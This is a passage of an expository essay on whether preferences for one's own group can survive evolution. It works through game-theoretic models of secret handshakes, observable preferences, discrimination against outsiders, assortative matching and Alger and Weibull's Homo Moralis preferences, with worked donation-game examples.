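# Can Preferences for One's Own Group Survive Evolution When Partners Can Be Found Across Groups?

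## The question and the concepts it needs

Many people prefer to trade, work, worship and marry among people who resemble them, and they often treat those people better than everyone else. Social scientists call these tendencies parochial. Economists and evolutionary biologists study them with mathematical models of a population in which more successful behaviors become more common over time, through reproduction or through imitation and upbringing.

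In such a model, a parochial preference looks like a handicap. Suppose 30% of a town's people speak a minority language, and one of them will do business only with fellow speakers. That person rules out 70% of the town, including some people who would have been excellent partners. An otherwise identical neighbour who will deal with anyone should do at least as well, and usually better. After enough generations, the preference should disappear.

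Kindness to insiders is similarly hard to explain even when nobody chooses partners. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, point out that people who help only their own group earn less than they would if everyone helped everyone. Unless the model includes some further assumption, each of them also earns less than a person who helps nobody.

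### How preferences evolve

The usual tool for such questions is the indirect evolutionary approach, which the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992. Economists had mostly taken preferences as given, but Güth and Yaari wanted to derive them. Their approach distinguishes utility from material payoff. A person's utility function describes what the person wants, while the material payoff is what an interaction yields in fitness or worldly success, whether or not the person cares about it. People with the same utility function belong to the same preference type.

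In the short run, preferences are fixed, and people act on them until behaviour settles into an equilibrium, where each person maximises their own utility given what the others do. This behaviour determines their material payoffs. In the long run, preference types with higher average material payoffs become more common, which changes the mix of people everyone meets, and the process repeats. Preferences need not be passed on genetically. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, note that children also form their values by taking parents and peers as role models.

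A trust game that Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt analyse in *From Teleology to Evolution* shows how people who want something other than material success could also win such a contest. A first player decides whether to trust a second. Without trust, the first player gets, say, 0.4 and the second gets nothing. With trust, the second player can reward the first, so that the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.6, or exploit the first, so that the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Now suppose some second players have a conscience that takes 0.5 off the subjective value of exploiting. Exploitation is then worth only 0.5 to them, less than the 0.6 from rewarding, so they reward. The 0.5 taken off is a feeling and does not count towards material success.

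If first players can see who has a conscience, they trust those people and refuse everyone else. The conscientious then earn 0.6 as second players and the unscrupulous earn 0, so conscience spreads. If first players cannot see who has a conscience, they must treat both types alike, and when they trust, the unscrupulous earn 1 while the conscientious earn 0.6. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) makes the point more generally by distinguishing a preference's direct and indirect effects on its bearer's payoff. The direct effect is negative when the preference departs from material self-interest, but the indirect effect, which comes through the reactions of others, can be positive.

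A parochial preference is a departure of this sort. Someone who gets no satisfaction from a profitable deal with an outsider acts against their own material interest, and the preference can last only if something else makes up the loss. In most models in this tradition, people are paired at random, and any compensation comes from how they behave once paired. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, add that preferences also influence whom people pair with. This is a considerable addition for parochial preferences, which are largely about the choice of partners.

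Some models leave out utility and let behaviour itself evolve, as if each person were born with a fixed rule of conduct. Huck and Oechssler call this the direct approach and regard its difference from models with utility as one of degree. Preferences can produce the same behaviour as a fixed rule. A person whose satisfaction from helping an insider always exceeds what they give up, and who gets no satisfaction from helping an outsider, will always help insiders and never help outsiders.

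### Evolutionary stability

A preference survives, in the sense most of this literature uses, if it is evolutionarily stable: once common, it does better in material payoff than any rare newcomer. The idea comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, defined it for strategies. Write E(J, I) for the expected payoff of an individual who plays J against one who plays I. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

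- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

When a few newcomers playing J enter a large population playing I, nearly everyone they meet plays I, so J's success depends mainly on how well it does against I. If J does worse against I than I does against itself, J dies out. If the two do equally well against I, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with newcomers, and I is stable only if it does better in those than J does. A game can have more than one stable strategy, so where a population ends up may depend on where it started.

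Maynard Smith could treat utility and contribution to fitness as the same thing because the contestants were animals. The indirect approach separates the two, so the definition of stability needs adjusting. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) compares a common utility function with a rare one. The common one is stable against the rare one if its bearers earn strictly more material payoff in every possible equilibrium of the mixed population, as long as bearers of the rare one are few enough. A utility function is unstable if some rival, whenever it is rare, earns more in at least one equilibrium, and some utility functions are neither stable nor unstable.

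Wang and Wu instead ask whether a preference type earns on average at least as much as any competitor, however common the competitor is. This test covers large invasions as well as small ones, but a type can pass it by only tying with a rival, in which case it does not drive the rival out. The meaning of "survival" therefore depends on the test a paper uses.

### What counts as parochial

The word covers at least three tendencies. Wang and Wu note that some researchers use it for favouring members of one's own group and others for hostility towards other groups, while researchers on social networks commonly assume a preference for associating with similar people. A shopkeeper who serves everyone but gives fellow believers a discount shows in-group favouritism, which means treating insiders better. One who charges everyone the same price but accepts only a fellow believer as a business partner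 has a preference about partners. A third who would lose money to see an outsider's shop fail shows hostility.

Each of these tendencies involves a different loss. The shopkeeper loses some money each time an insider gets the discount, someone who refuses outside partners loses whatever those partners would have brought, and someone hostile gives up whatever it takes to do harm. A mechanism that makes up for one of these losses may not make up for the others. The tendencies also don't reliably occur together in the same people. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reports experiments in which people's extra generosity and trust towards their own group was unrelated to how much they competed with its members. Some participants who were kind to insiders also competed hardest against them.

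Behaviour alone does not reveal the preference behind it, either. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, distinguish caring more about the welfare of insiders from believing that insiders behave better. A shopkeeper who gives credit only to fellow believers may simply expect them to repay it. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, people have no bias. They help anyone with a good reputation and judge everyone by the same rule. But each group shares gossip among its own members, and once a few errors occur, insiders tend to have better reputations than outsiders and so receive more help.

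The same caution applies to patterns of contact. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to interact more often than they would by chance, whatever the cause. A preference for similar people produces it, but so do family ties and neighbourhoods where similar people live near each other.

### Two meanings of "own kind"

The phrase "own kind" is also ambiguous, and this causes more confusion because it is easy to miss. It can mean people with the same preference type, or people in the same group, that is, people who share a visible mark such as language, religion or colour. Wang and Wu mean preference type. Their parochial agents get utility only from partners with the same utility function, whatever those partners look like. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri (2024), in *Strategy assortativity and the evolution of parochialism*, mean the visible group. Their parochial individuals cooperate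 only with members of their own cultural group. Both papers use the word "type", Wang and Wu for the utility function and Bilancini and colleagues for the cultural group.

An example from Bilancini and colleagues shows how much the two meanings can differ. In a population of Christians and Muslims, people who want to cooperate only with Christians tend to go to a church, those who want to cooperate only with Muslims tend to go to a mosque, and those who want to cooperate with everybody tend to go to a non-religious volunteering association. Two volunteers of different faiths share a rule of conduct but belong to different groups, while a Christian at the church and a Christian at the association belong to the same group but follow different rules. A parochial Christian and a parochial Muslim share neither a group nor a rule, even though both are parochial, because one cooperates only with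 Christians and the other only with Muslims.

The two meanings can be combined. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* models an insider as someone with both the same fixed trait and the same level of prejudice, so a tolerant person counts as an outsider to prejudiced people with the same trait. But a result proved for one meaning does not automatically hold for the other. A preference type determines how its bearer will behave in a given situation but may be invisible, while a visible mark is easy to recognise but may not predict behaviour.

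### A baseline: random meetings between two groups

The simplest case has two visible groups and no choice of partners. Each pair plays the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates, giving the partner a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, or defects, doing nothing. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates the game with two people who could each donate blood that the other needs. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0 each. If only one cooperates, that player earns −1 and the partner earns 3. Each player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

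Now suppose 70% of the population belongs to a majority group and 30% to a minority. People can see a partner's group but not the partner's intentions, so they can follow one of four rules. A universal cooperator cooperates with everyone, a parochial cooperator only with their own group, a reverse cooperator only with the other group, and an egoist with no one. Each person plays once with a randomly drawn partner, so nobody can build a reputation or return a favour.

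In the model of Bilancini and colleagues, when meetings are entirely random, a person's expected material payoff is b times the share of the population that cooperates with the person's group, minus c times the share with which the person cooperates. Partners respond only to the visible mark and not to the person's own rule, so all members of a group receive the same expected benefit and only their costs differ.

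| Rule | Expected cost to a majority member | Expected cost to a minority member |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cooperator | 1 | 1 |
| Parochial cooperator | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reverse cooperator | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Egoist | 0 | 0 |

In a population of universal cooperators, everyone expects a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, for a payoff of 2. A parochial cooperator who appears in the majority still receives 3, because the others help everyone, but has an expected cost of only 0.7 and so earns 2.3. One who appears in the minority earns 2.7. Parochial cooperation therefore displaces universal cooperation in both groups. An egoist in the original population would earn even more, 3.

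Suppose that everyone practices parochial cooperation. Majority members get help from 70% of the people they meet, which is worth 2.1, and they earn 1.4 after costs. Minority members get help from 30%, worth 0.9, and earn 0.6. Everyone earns less than under universal cooperation, as Nakamura and Masuda observed. An egoist would earn more, 2.1 in the majority or 0.9 in the minority, so egoism spreads until everyone earns 0. Egoism then persists because anyone who helps among egoists bears a cost and gets nothing back, so it meets the first of Maynard Smith's conditions.

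Parochial cooperators beat universal cooperators in this model only because they help fewer people, not because loyalty itself benefits them. In the majority, reverse cooperators do better than parochial ones, because there are fewer outsiders to help and they give up less by helping them. Parochial cooperators also lose nothing by refusing to help outsiders, since the game is played once and nobody can turn a partner down. The townsman's loss from refusing to trade appears only in models where people can look for partners and reject them.

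On Alger and Weibull's reading of the literature, evolution favours pure material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed, so that rare newcomers almost never meet each other. The baseline, where egoists win, has all of these features. Other preferences can do better when rare newcomers meet each other more often than they would by chance, or when people know each other's preferences. Choice of partners can by itself make rare newcomers meet more often. But whatever the mechanism, parochial cooperators must receive more help than egoists of the same group do, and the extra help must be enough to make up for what they lose by helping.

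## Recognising one's own kind when partners are assigned at random

Egoists win in the baseline because nobody can tell them apart from helpers. The models in this section still pair people at random but let them recognise, at least some of the time, what kind of person their partner is. "Own kind" here means people with the same preference type or rule of conduct, and visible groups play no part in these models.

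### The secret handshake

Arthur Robson described the simplest form of recognition in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). His main example is a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the partner does. Suppose two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector earns 1. Cooperation and defection are both evolutionarily stable in this game, although everyone would be better off cooperating. In a population of defectors, newcomers who cooperate with everyone earn −1 in nearly every meeting and die out.

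Robson's newcomers instead carry a signal that doesn't lower their payoff. They cooperate with partners who give it and defect against everyone else. The residents don't know the signal, so they treat the newcomers as they treat each other. If newcomers make up 1% of the population, they earn 0 in 99% of their meetings and 2 in the rest, an average of 0.02. Residents earn 0. As the newcomers spread, they meet each other more often and their lead grows. The same argument applies to any game where one stable strategy yields less than another.

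The signal works like a secret handshake. Its users show mild in-group favouritism, doing something extra for each other and treating everyone else as the residents do. They lose nothing when they meet a resident, so they can invade while still rare.

Faking the handshake is a disadvantage in the coordination game, where a mimic who gives the signal and then defects earns 1 from a cooperating partner, while an honest user earns 2. But it is an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, handshakers invade a population of egoists as before, until everyone cooperates and earns 2. A mimic who now appears earns 3. If mimics reach a share *m* of the population, honest handshakers earn 2(1 − *m*) − *m* = 2 − 3*m* and mimics earn 3(1 − *m*) = 3 − 3*m*. The mimics are always ahead by 1, the cost of helping, so they take over and everyone earns 0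 again. Robson concluded that handshakers can improve matters in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma only temporarily. In the repeated game, where cooperation can be part of a stable strategy, the argument seemed to imply that cooperation would inevitably evolve in the end.

After the mimics win, people with a new handshake can start the process again. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied this cycle with handshakes that reduce the giver's payoff. They found that as mutations become extremely rare, people cooperate half the time on average, though the journal version states only that they cooperate a positive fraction of the time. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods. It generally did better when the payoff from mutual cooperation was much higher than from mutual defection,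 and when exploiting a cooperator added little to that payoff. In some cases, however, a bigger reward for exploitation led to more cooperation.

Mimicry also helps explain why parochial cooperators did so badly in the baseline. At first, only cooperators know a new handshake. But a group's egoists share its language or skin colour, so someone who helps everyone with that mark also helps egoists, as if mimics had already learned the handshake. Such a mark can be more useful if inheritance and local interaction link it to how people behave.

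### When preferences are visible

Mimicry would be impossible if people could see each other's preferences directly. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya model people who can have any preferences over the outcomes of a game and who observe a partner's preferences with some fixed probability. When people always observe them, only efficient play survives, which here means the best that two people can do by behaving alike. When they never observe them, people play an equilibrium of the material game, as if everyone cared only about their own material payoff.

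Herold and Kuzmics (2009) explain in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* that the argument for efficiency is close to Robson's. The handshake is no longer secret, but the residents don't act on it. Their preferences concern only what each player does, so they have no reason to treat a newcomer differently unless the newcomer behaves differently.

Suppose the residents play the donation game and get satisfaction only when they and their partner do different things. A resident prefers to defect if the partner cooperates more than half the time, and to cooperate if the partner does so less than half the time. When two residents follow the same rule, each must therefore cooperate exactly half the time, and each earns 1 on average. Suppose newcomers then arrive who get satisfaction only when both players do the same thing. A newcomer and a resident also each cooperate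 half the time, because any other behaviour would give one of them a reason to change. But two newcomers can both cooperate and earn 2 each. Newcomers do as well against residents as residents do, and better among themselves, so they spread.

These newcomers behave parochially without parochial preferences. They want the same thing from every partner, and they cooperate less with residents only because residents cooperate less with them. Once they have replaced the residents, the whole population cooperates.

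If people cannot observe each other's preferences, an egoist can enter the original population and defect every time. Residents cannot identify the egoist, so they still cooperate with it half the time. The egoist therefore earns 1.5, while residents earn about 1. Wang and Wu cite a similar result by Güth and Kliemt (1998), in which people who cooperate only with certain types die out when types are unobservable.

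### Preferences that depend on the partner's type

Herold and Kuzmics keep almost all of this model but allow plastic preferences, which depend on the partner's preference type. Residents can now care about who a newcomer is as well as what the newcomer does, and the conclusion about efficiency no longer holds.

The proof uses types with two sets of preferences. Towards their own type, their preferences lead to some particular behaviour, which may be efficient or wasteful. Towards outsiders, meaning anyone of a different type, even someone who would gladly cooperate, they want to make the partner's material payoff as small as possible and give no weight to their own. They cannot push it below what game theorists call the minmax payoff, the most that a player can secure however the partner behaves. In the donation game this is 0, because a player who never helps cannot lose anything.

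Suppose the residents from the last example, who cooperate half the time, keep their old preferences towards each other but now want to harm everyone else. In the donation game, they defect against newcomers, because cooperating would give the newcomer 3. The newcomers, who like to do what their partner does, defect in return. With 99% residents and 1% newcomers, the material payoffs are as follows.

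| | Residents ignore the partner's type | Residents discriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Resident, meeting a resident | 1 | 1 |
| Resident, meeting a newcomer | 1 | 0 |
| Newcomer, meeting a resident | 1 | 0 |
| Newcomer, meeting a newcomer | 2 | 2 |
| Resident's average | 1 | 0.99 |
| Newcomer's average | 1.01 | 0.02 |

The discriminating residents resist the invasion even though they treat each other no better than before. No other newcomer could earn more from them, because nobody can get more than 0 from a partner who always defects. The residents only need to see that a newcomer is not one of them, without knowing which type it has.

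These residents lose nothing by defecting against outsiders, because defecting is also the selfish choice. An observer could not tell from their behaviour alone whether they were hostile or merely selfish towards outsiders. In the coordination game, hostility can conflict with self-interest, because residents who cooperate with each other and defect against newcomers give up as much as 2 whenever they meet a newcomer who would have cooperated. This loss is small on average when newcomers are rare. If newcomers make up 1% of the population, a resident gives up at most 0.02 on average, while the newcomers face hostility in 99% of their meetings.

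Herold and Kuzmics prove the result for every symmetric two-player game. If types are visible or nearly visible, discriminating types can sustain any behaviour that two people of the same type might share, as long as it gives them more than the minmax payoff. People who cared only about their own material payoff could invade a population that earned less, since they could always secure the minmax. The test here, like Alger and Weibull's, requires residents to earn strictly more than any rare newcomer, so residents can pass it without being as hostile as possible to newcomers.

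Preferences that ignore the partner's type can never pass this test. For any such preference, there could be another that leads to the same behaviour towards everyone now present but different behaviour towards some type that has not yet appeared. Individuals with either preference earn the same, so the original preference cannot drive out the other.

Herold and Kuzmics argue that such a tie can matter. Suppose that preferences of this kind keep everyone cooperating in the donation game, so that everyone earns 2. Their twins behave in the same way, but if they met one particular type, now absent, they would care only about its material payoff. Nothing selects against the twins, so they could replace the originals by chance. If the favoured type then appears, it can receive 3 from nearly everyone it meets and give nothing back. The argument applies to any game in which someone can earn more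 than the efficient payoff by taking advantage of a partner. It shows how indifference to a partner's type could disappear, but not that it usually would.

The discriminating types are also stable only against small invasions. In the example, if newcomers make up a share *s* of the population, they earn 2*s* and residents earn 1 − *s*, so the newcomers earn more once their share exceeds one third. The residents would therefore fail Wang and Wu's test, which a preference type must pass however common its competitor is.

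We can also infer very little from the result about how people treat their own kind. Herold and Kuzmics suggest that separate societies could play the same game in very different ways, each protected by its treatment of outsiders. A type whose members waste most of what they could gain together can be as secure against small invasions as one whose members cooperate fully.

The assumption most open to doubt is that people can see each other's preferences. Herold and Kuzmics accept that people might lie about their preferences when the answer affects how others treat them. They point out that researchers often take observability to mean that people with different preferences differ in a way they cannot hide, as if they had visibly different genes. Membership in a visible group doesn't reveal a person's preferences in this way if the group's members have different preferences.

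### When recognition is unreliable

Recognition does not always have to be nearly perfect. In the donation game, discriminating residents cooperate with each other and defect against anyone they recognise as an outsider. They also cooperate when they cannot identify a partner, because almost everyone they meet is of their own type. If they recognise an outsider with probability *p*, an egoist who enters the population receives help only when unrecognised and earns 3(1 − *p*), while residents earn about 2. The residents do better if *p* is greater than 1/3 or, for any benefit *b* and cost *c*, if *p* > *c*/*b*. When *c* is small relative to *b*, residents can fail to recognise most of the outsiders they meet and still earn more than the egoist.

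This threshold applies to one game and one kind of resident. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that, among preferences that ignore the partner's type, survival still requires efficient play if recognition is almost perfect and self-interested equilibrium play if it is almost absent. The latter requirement still holds when plastic preferences are allowed. According to Herold and Kuzmics, between these extremes the range of behaviour that discriminating types can sustain grows gradually with *p* in some games and jumps at a particular value in others.

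### Loyalty, universalism and particularism

People often describe a preference for their own kind as loyalty. Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, ask whether loyalty could survive evolution. They draw on moral foundations theory, an account by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues in which moral judgments rest on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In their model, people are paired at random and each chooses between two actions. In the main version, they can see each other's preferences. Each moral principle adds a bonus to a person's utility in certain outcomes.

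In this model, people are loyal to partners who behave well. Avataneo and colleagues acknowledge that a natural definition of loyalty would be kindness to an in-group and spite towards an out-group, but their model has no groups. Their definition starts from the action that would be best for the pair if both took it. A loyal person gets a bonus for doing what is best for a partner who takes that action, or what is worst for a partner who does not. In the donation game, this rewards cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector.

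Loyalty is stable in all coordination games, under a test that lets newcomers tie with residents but not beat them. In the donation game, it rewards mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the same two outcomes as fairness, the preference for equal payoffs, which Avataneo and colleagues find to be stable in every type of game. But the size of the bonus matters. Someone who exploits a cooperator earns 3 instead of 2, so the bonus for mutual cooperation must be at least 1 to remove the temptation to defect. If the bonus is 10, and there is none for mutual defection, a loyal person would rather cooperate than defect even with a partner who cooperates only 20% of the time. On average, that partner earns 2.8 and the loyal person loses 0.4. Avataneo and colleagues call it moral overdrive when morality dominates material payoffs entirely. They find that it can be stable in some games, but never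 in one where it makes people materially better off than self-interested play would.

A loyal person in this sense treats a cooperative stranger just as well as a cooperative neighbour. The stability of loyalty is therefore evidence that a kind of reciprocity can survive, but it does not show that a preference for one's own group would.

Michelle Avataneo's working paper *The Evolutionary Success of Moral Universalism vs Moral Particularism* (2026) also allows preferences to depend on the partner's type. As Wang and Wu summarise it, evolution favours universalism when people are unlikely to interact with the same partner again and particularism when they are likely to. In Herold and Kuzmics's model, by contrast, discriminating types are stable even though each pair plays only once.

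## Meeting one's own kind more often than chance

Cooperators can benefit from each other's help without recognising one another, as long as they meet often enough. Siblings who learned the same values from a parent often deal with each other, and so do neighbours who picked up the same habits. "Own kind" still means people with the same preference type or rule of conduct; visible groups and labels come later. People do not choose their partners in these models, although choice can also produce assortment.

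### Bergstrom's index of assortativity

In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Bergstrom (2003) worked out how much assortment is needed for cooperation. People in the model are hardwired to either cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma. The index of assortativity is the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector meets a cooperator. The index is 0 if pairs form at random, because both chances then equal the share of cooperators in the population, and 1 if like always meets like.

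Let *p* be the cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator, *q* the defector's chance, and σ = *p* − *q* the index. In the donation game, a cooperator expects *pb* − *c* and a defector expects *qb*. Cooperators therefore earn more when (*p* − *q*)*b* > *c*, that is, when

σ*b* > *c*.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the index must exceed 1/3. Suppose it is 0.5, because half of all meetings pair people of the same type and the other half are random. If 10% of the population cooperates, cooperators meet each other 55% of the time and earn 0.65, while defectors meet cooperators 5% of the time and earn 0.15. If 90% cooperates, the payoffs are 1.85 and 1.35. Cooperators earn 0.5 more in both cases, so they can spread from very small numbers and still do better than defectors once they are common.

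Alger and Weibull calculate the index for some familiar situations in *Homo Moralis* (2013). Suppose each child takes on the values of one parent at random. A child with a rare new value almost certainly got it from a parent whose spouse did not have it, so a brother or sister has an even chance of having it too. A child without the value almost never has a sibling with it. The index for siblings is therefore 1/2, and for half-siblings it is 1/4. These equal the biological coefficients of relatedness, and Bergstrom's condition then has the form of Hamilton's rule, the biologists' condition for helping relatives. But the calculation works equally well if children learn their values.

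Unrelated people can also meet assortatively. Alger and Weibull imagine business students who form partnerships after graduation. A teacher at one of many schools introduces new ideas about ethics, which influence 40 students in a class of 100. Half of all partnerships form between classmates, and nobody considers ethics when choosing a partner. A student with the new ethics partners with a classmate half the time, and 39 of the 99 classmates share the new ethics, so the index is about 0.2. This is too low for cooperation when the benefit is only three times the cost. The teacher would have to influence at least 68 of the 100 students.

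### A preference that favours nobody

Alger and Weibull's main question is which preferences evolve when people cannot see each other's preferences and the matching process has a fixed index of assortativity. They find that a particular mixture of selfishness and morality is stable. If π(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from doing *x* when one's partner does *y*, a person with this mixture maximises

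(1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*).

The first term is the person's own payoff. The second is what the person would earn if the partner acted the same way. Alger and Weibull compare this second term to Kant's rule of acting only as one could want everyone to act, and they call κ the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the person is purely selfish, and at κ = 1 the person does whatever would be best if both did it. The stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity.

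The donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 gives the following utilities.

| | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | 2 | 2 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Cooperate with a defector | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Defect against a defector | 0 | 0 |

Someone with κ = 0.5 who defects against a cooperator earns 3 but would earn 0 if both defected, so this person values defecting at the average, 1.5. This person prefers to cooperate whatever the partner does. Someone with κ = 0.2 always prefers to defect. The preference switches at κ = 1/3, the same threshold as in Bergstrom's condition.

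To see why this preference is stable, suppose the index is 0.5 and everyone has κ = 0.5. They all cooperate and earn 2. A rare egoist meets a cooperator half the time and earns 3, and meets another egoist half the time and earns 0. The egoist's average material payoff is 1.5, which is also the utility residents assign to defecting. The two are equal because, when κ equals the index, the residents' utility from any action is what a rare newcomer would earn by taking it. The residents already choose the action with the highest utility, so no newcomer can earn more by taking a different one.

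Alger and Weibull prove that this type is stable against any rare type that would behave differently, if it always has a single best response to its own behaviour. They also show that some newcomer can invade a population with any other preference that leads to a single, different behaviour. Selfishness is stable when the index is 0, and it can survive at a low positive index if it leads to the same behaviour as the moral preference. In the donation game, both lead to defection when the index is below 1/3, so selection favours neither.

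Cooperation can increase gradually as the index rises. In Alger and Weibull's example of a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 5 each, two defectors earn 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 7 and leaves the cooperator with 2. People with the stable preference begin to cooperate some of the time when the index passes 1/4, and all the time once it reaches 2/3.

Someone with this preference favours no one, and gives the same weight to "what if we both did this?" whether the partner is a sibling, a stranger or an egoist. The preference need not involve goodwill either. In an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull, two people earn nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, the one who takes the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. In a country where everyone takes the first action, natives earn nothing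 from each other. A selfish visitor takes the second action, earning 1 and giving the native 2. A perfectly moral visitor picks each action half the time, because that would be best if both partners chose that way, so the native gets only 1 on average and would rather meet the selfish visitor.

Assortment can thus support cooperation in place of in-group bias. Robson's handshakers help only each other, whereas cooperators under assortative matching can help everyone they meet, because enough of those people are cooperators.

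### What changes when groups are visible

This impartiality depends on people knowing nothing about a partner that would change the odds of meeting their own type. Alger and Weibull also consider people who can see a partner's group but not the partner's preferences. The stable degree of morality can then differ between partners.

In the business-school example, the new ethics arise in only one class. When a student with the new ethics meets someone from another class, that person always has the old ethics, so the index between classes is 0. Within the class, the index is 39/99, or about 0.39. The stable preference is therefore moral towards classmates and selfish towards everyone else.

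Suppose helping lowers a student's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 6, so that cooperation needs an index above 1/6. If students cannot tell who went to which school, the index is about 0.2 and everyone cooperates with everyone. If they can tell, they cooperate with classmates and defect against others. If helping raises the partner's payoff by only 3, nobody cooperates when students cannot tell who went to which school, but classmates cooperate when they can. Making groups visible can therefore reduce cooperation or make some cooperation possible.

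Here a preference for one's own group survives because people's group helps predict their preferences. Assortment between groups is zero because a new preference is assumed to start in a single group. If the same new ethics arose in several schools at once, some students who held them would meet others from different schools who did too, and the case for complete selfishness towards outsiders would weaken. Results can also differ when individuals assort by strategy between fixed groups.

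### Disputes about the moral preference

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a counterexample to the stability theorem. In their game, two partners each choose a level of effort. Both receive a benefit that rises with the two efforts but depends more on the larger one, and each loses the square of their own effort. With an index of 0.5, the moral residents all choose an effort of 1.5 and get a payoff of 3.75. A newcomer who likes 1.45 and 1.55 equally and picks between them at random gets about 3.75124.

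The advantage is tiny, but the newcomer should have none. It arises when two newcomers meet and happen to choose different efforts, which raises their joint benefit. The residents never consider this possibility, because they ask only what would happen if both partners chose the same effort. Akdeniz and colleagues regard the failure as relatively minor and repair the theorem by admitting only newcomers with concave utility functions, which rules out any with two separate favourite levels of effort.

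The problem grows when residents also choose at random. In another of their games, the benefit to each partner is four times the larger effort. With an index of assortativity of 0.5, moral residents can settle into choosing efforts uniformly at random between 1 and 2, which earns them about 4.33. Newcomers who choose 0.5 half the time and 2.5 half the time earn 4.75. Akdeniz and colleagues show that, if any preference is stable when people may randomise, it leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism that weights the partner's payoff by the index.

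This matters a lot for the theory of morality but much less for parochialism. An altruist of this sort cares equally about every partner, so is no more parochial than the moral person. The two also behave identically in the donation game. An altruist who puts a weight of 0.5 on the partner's payoff gives up 1 by helping and values the partner's gain at 1.5. Helping again becomes worthwhile at a weight of 1/3.

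Competition raises a more damaging objection, at least to applying the result to people. Suppose business partners from the same class also compete mainly with classmates for a limited number of positions. Cooperators then benefit from each other's help, but so do their closest rivals. Akdeniz and colleagues point out that if competition is as assortative as cooperation, no departure from selfishness evolves. Assortment helps only to the extent that people cooperate with their own type more than they compete with it. Recognising relatives can create this difference, because people can help a brother while competing with the whole population.

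Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that hidden preferences and assortment together explain human morality. Genetic differences between human groups are about as large as those between groups of other primates, though cultural differences are larger. People often behave morally towards unrelated strangers, with whom they have no genetic assortment. Humans are also unusually good at working out what others want, so their preferences may not be well hidden.

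### When assortativity itself evolves

Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given. But how much people mix can also depend on their genes and culture. *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity* (Newton, 2014) shows that Alger and Weibull's main result fails when assortativity evolves too. Behaviour that is inefficient, or that is not an equilibrium in material payoffs, then becomes unstable.

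The donation game shows how both inefficient and efficient populations can be unstable. In a population of egoists, everyone earns 0. Newcomers who cooperate and meet only each other earn 2 however rare they are, so they can invade. If instead everyone cooperates and the index is 0.5, egoists cannot invade under Alger and Weibull's assumptions, because they meet each other half the time. But an egoist who mixes at random meets a cooperator almost every time and earns nearly 3, while the residents earn 2. Universal cooperation is therefore unstable because, although efficient, it is not an equilibrium in material payoffs.

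In the donation game, whatever the residents do, newcomers can gain either by withdrawing to form their own circle or by mixing with the residents and behaving differently. Universal cooperation in Robson's coordination game prevents both. Newcomers cannot gain by withdrawing because cooperation is already efficient, and they cannot gain by mixing because defecting against a cooperator does not raise their payoff.

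The newcomers who overturn the egoists meet their own kind more often than chance, but their utility functions may include no preference for it, and they might be happy to cooperate with anyone. They succeed only if they can find each other while they are extremely rare and lose nothing by doing so.

Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, also let assortativity and cooperation evolve together. They find that either full assortativity or none can be stable in the long run. Full assortativity protects cooperators if it applies to everyone, because egoists then meet only other egoists. In the donation game, it no longer protects cooperators if an individual egoist can opt out. It therefore matters whether assortativity is a property of a society or of a person. Wu (2019), in *Labelling, homophily and preference evolution*, describes the process Nax and Rigos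 study as political.

### Meeting people with the same label

People who sort themselves by language, customs or origin meet others who look or sound like them but may not want the same things. Wu's model separates these two kinds of similarity. The population contains residents and newcomers, who have different preference types, and two labels, one typical of each type. Preferences are hidden, and some people may carry the other type's typical label. A person meets someone with the same label with probability *h*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Thus *h* measures homophily by label, which can be much greater than assortativity by preference type.

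Suppose that 90% of residents and 90% of newcomers carry the label typical of their type. In a population of a million with 1,000 newcomers, 900 newcomers carry the newcomers' label, but so do 99,900 residents, so fewer than 1% of the people with that label are newcomers. Even if newcomers met only people with their own label, they would almost always meet residents. As the newcomers become rarer, their chance of meeting each other falls towards zero, whatever the value of *h*.

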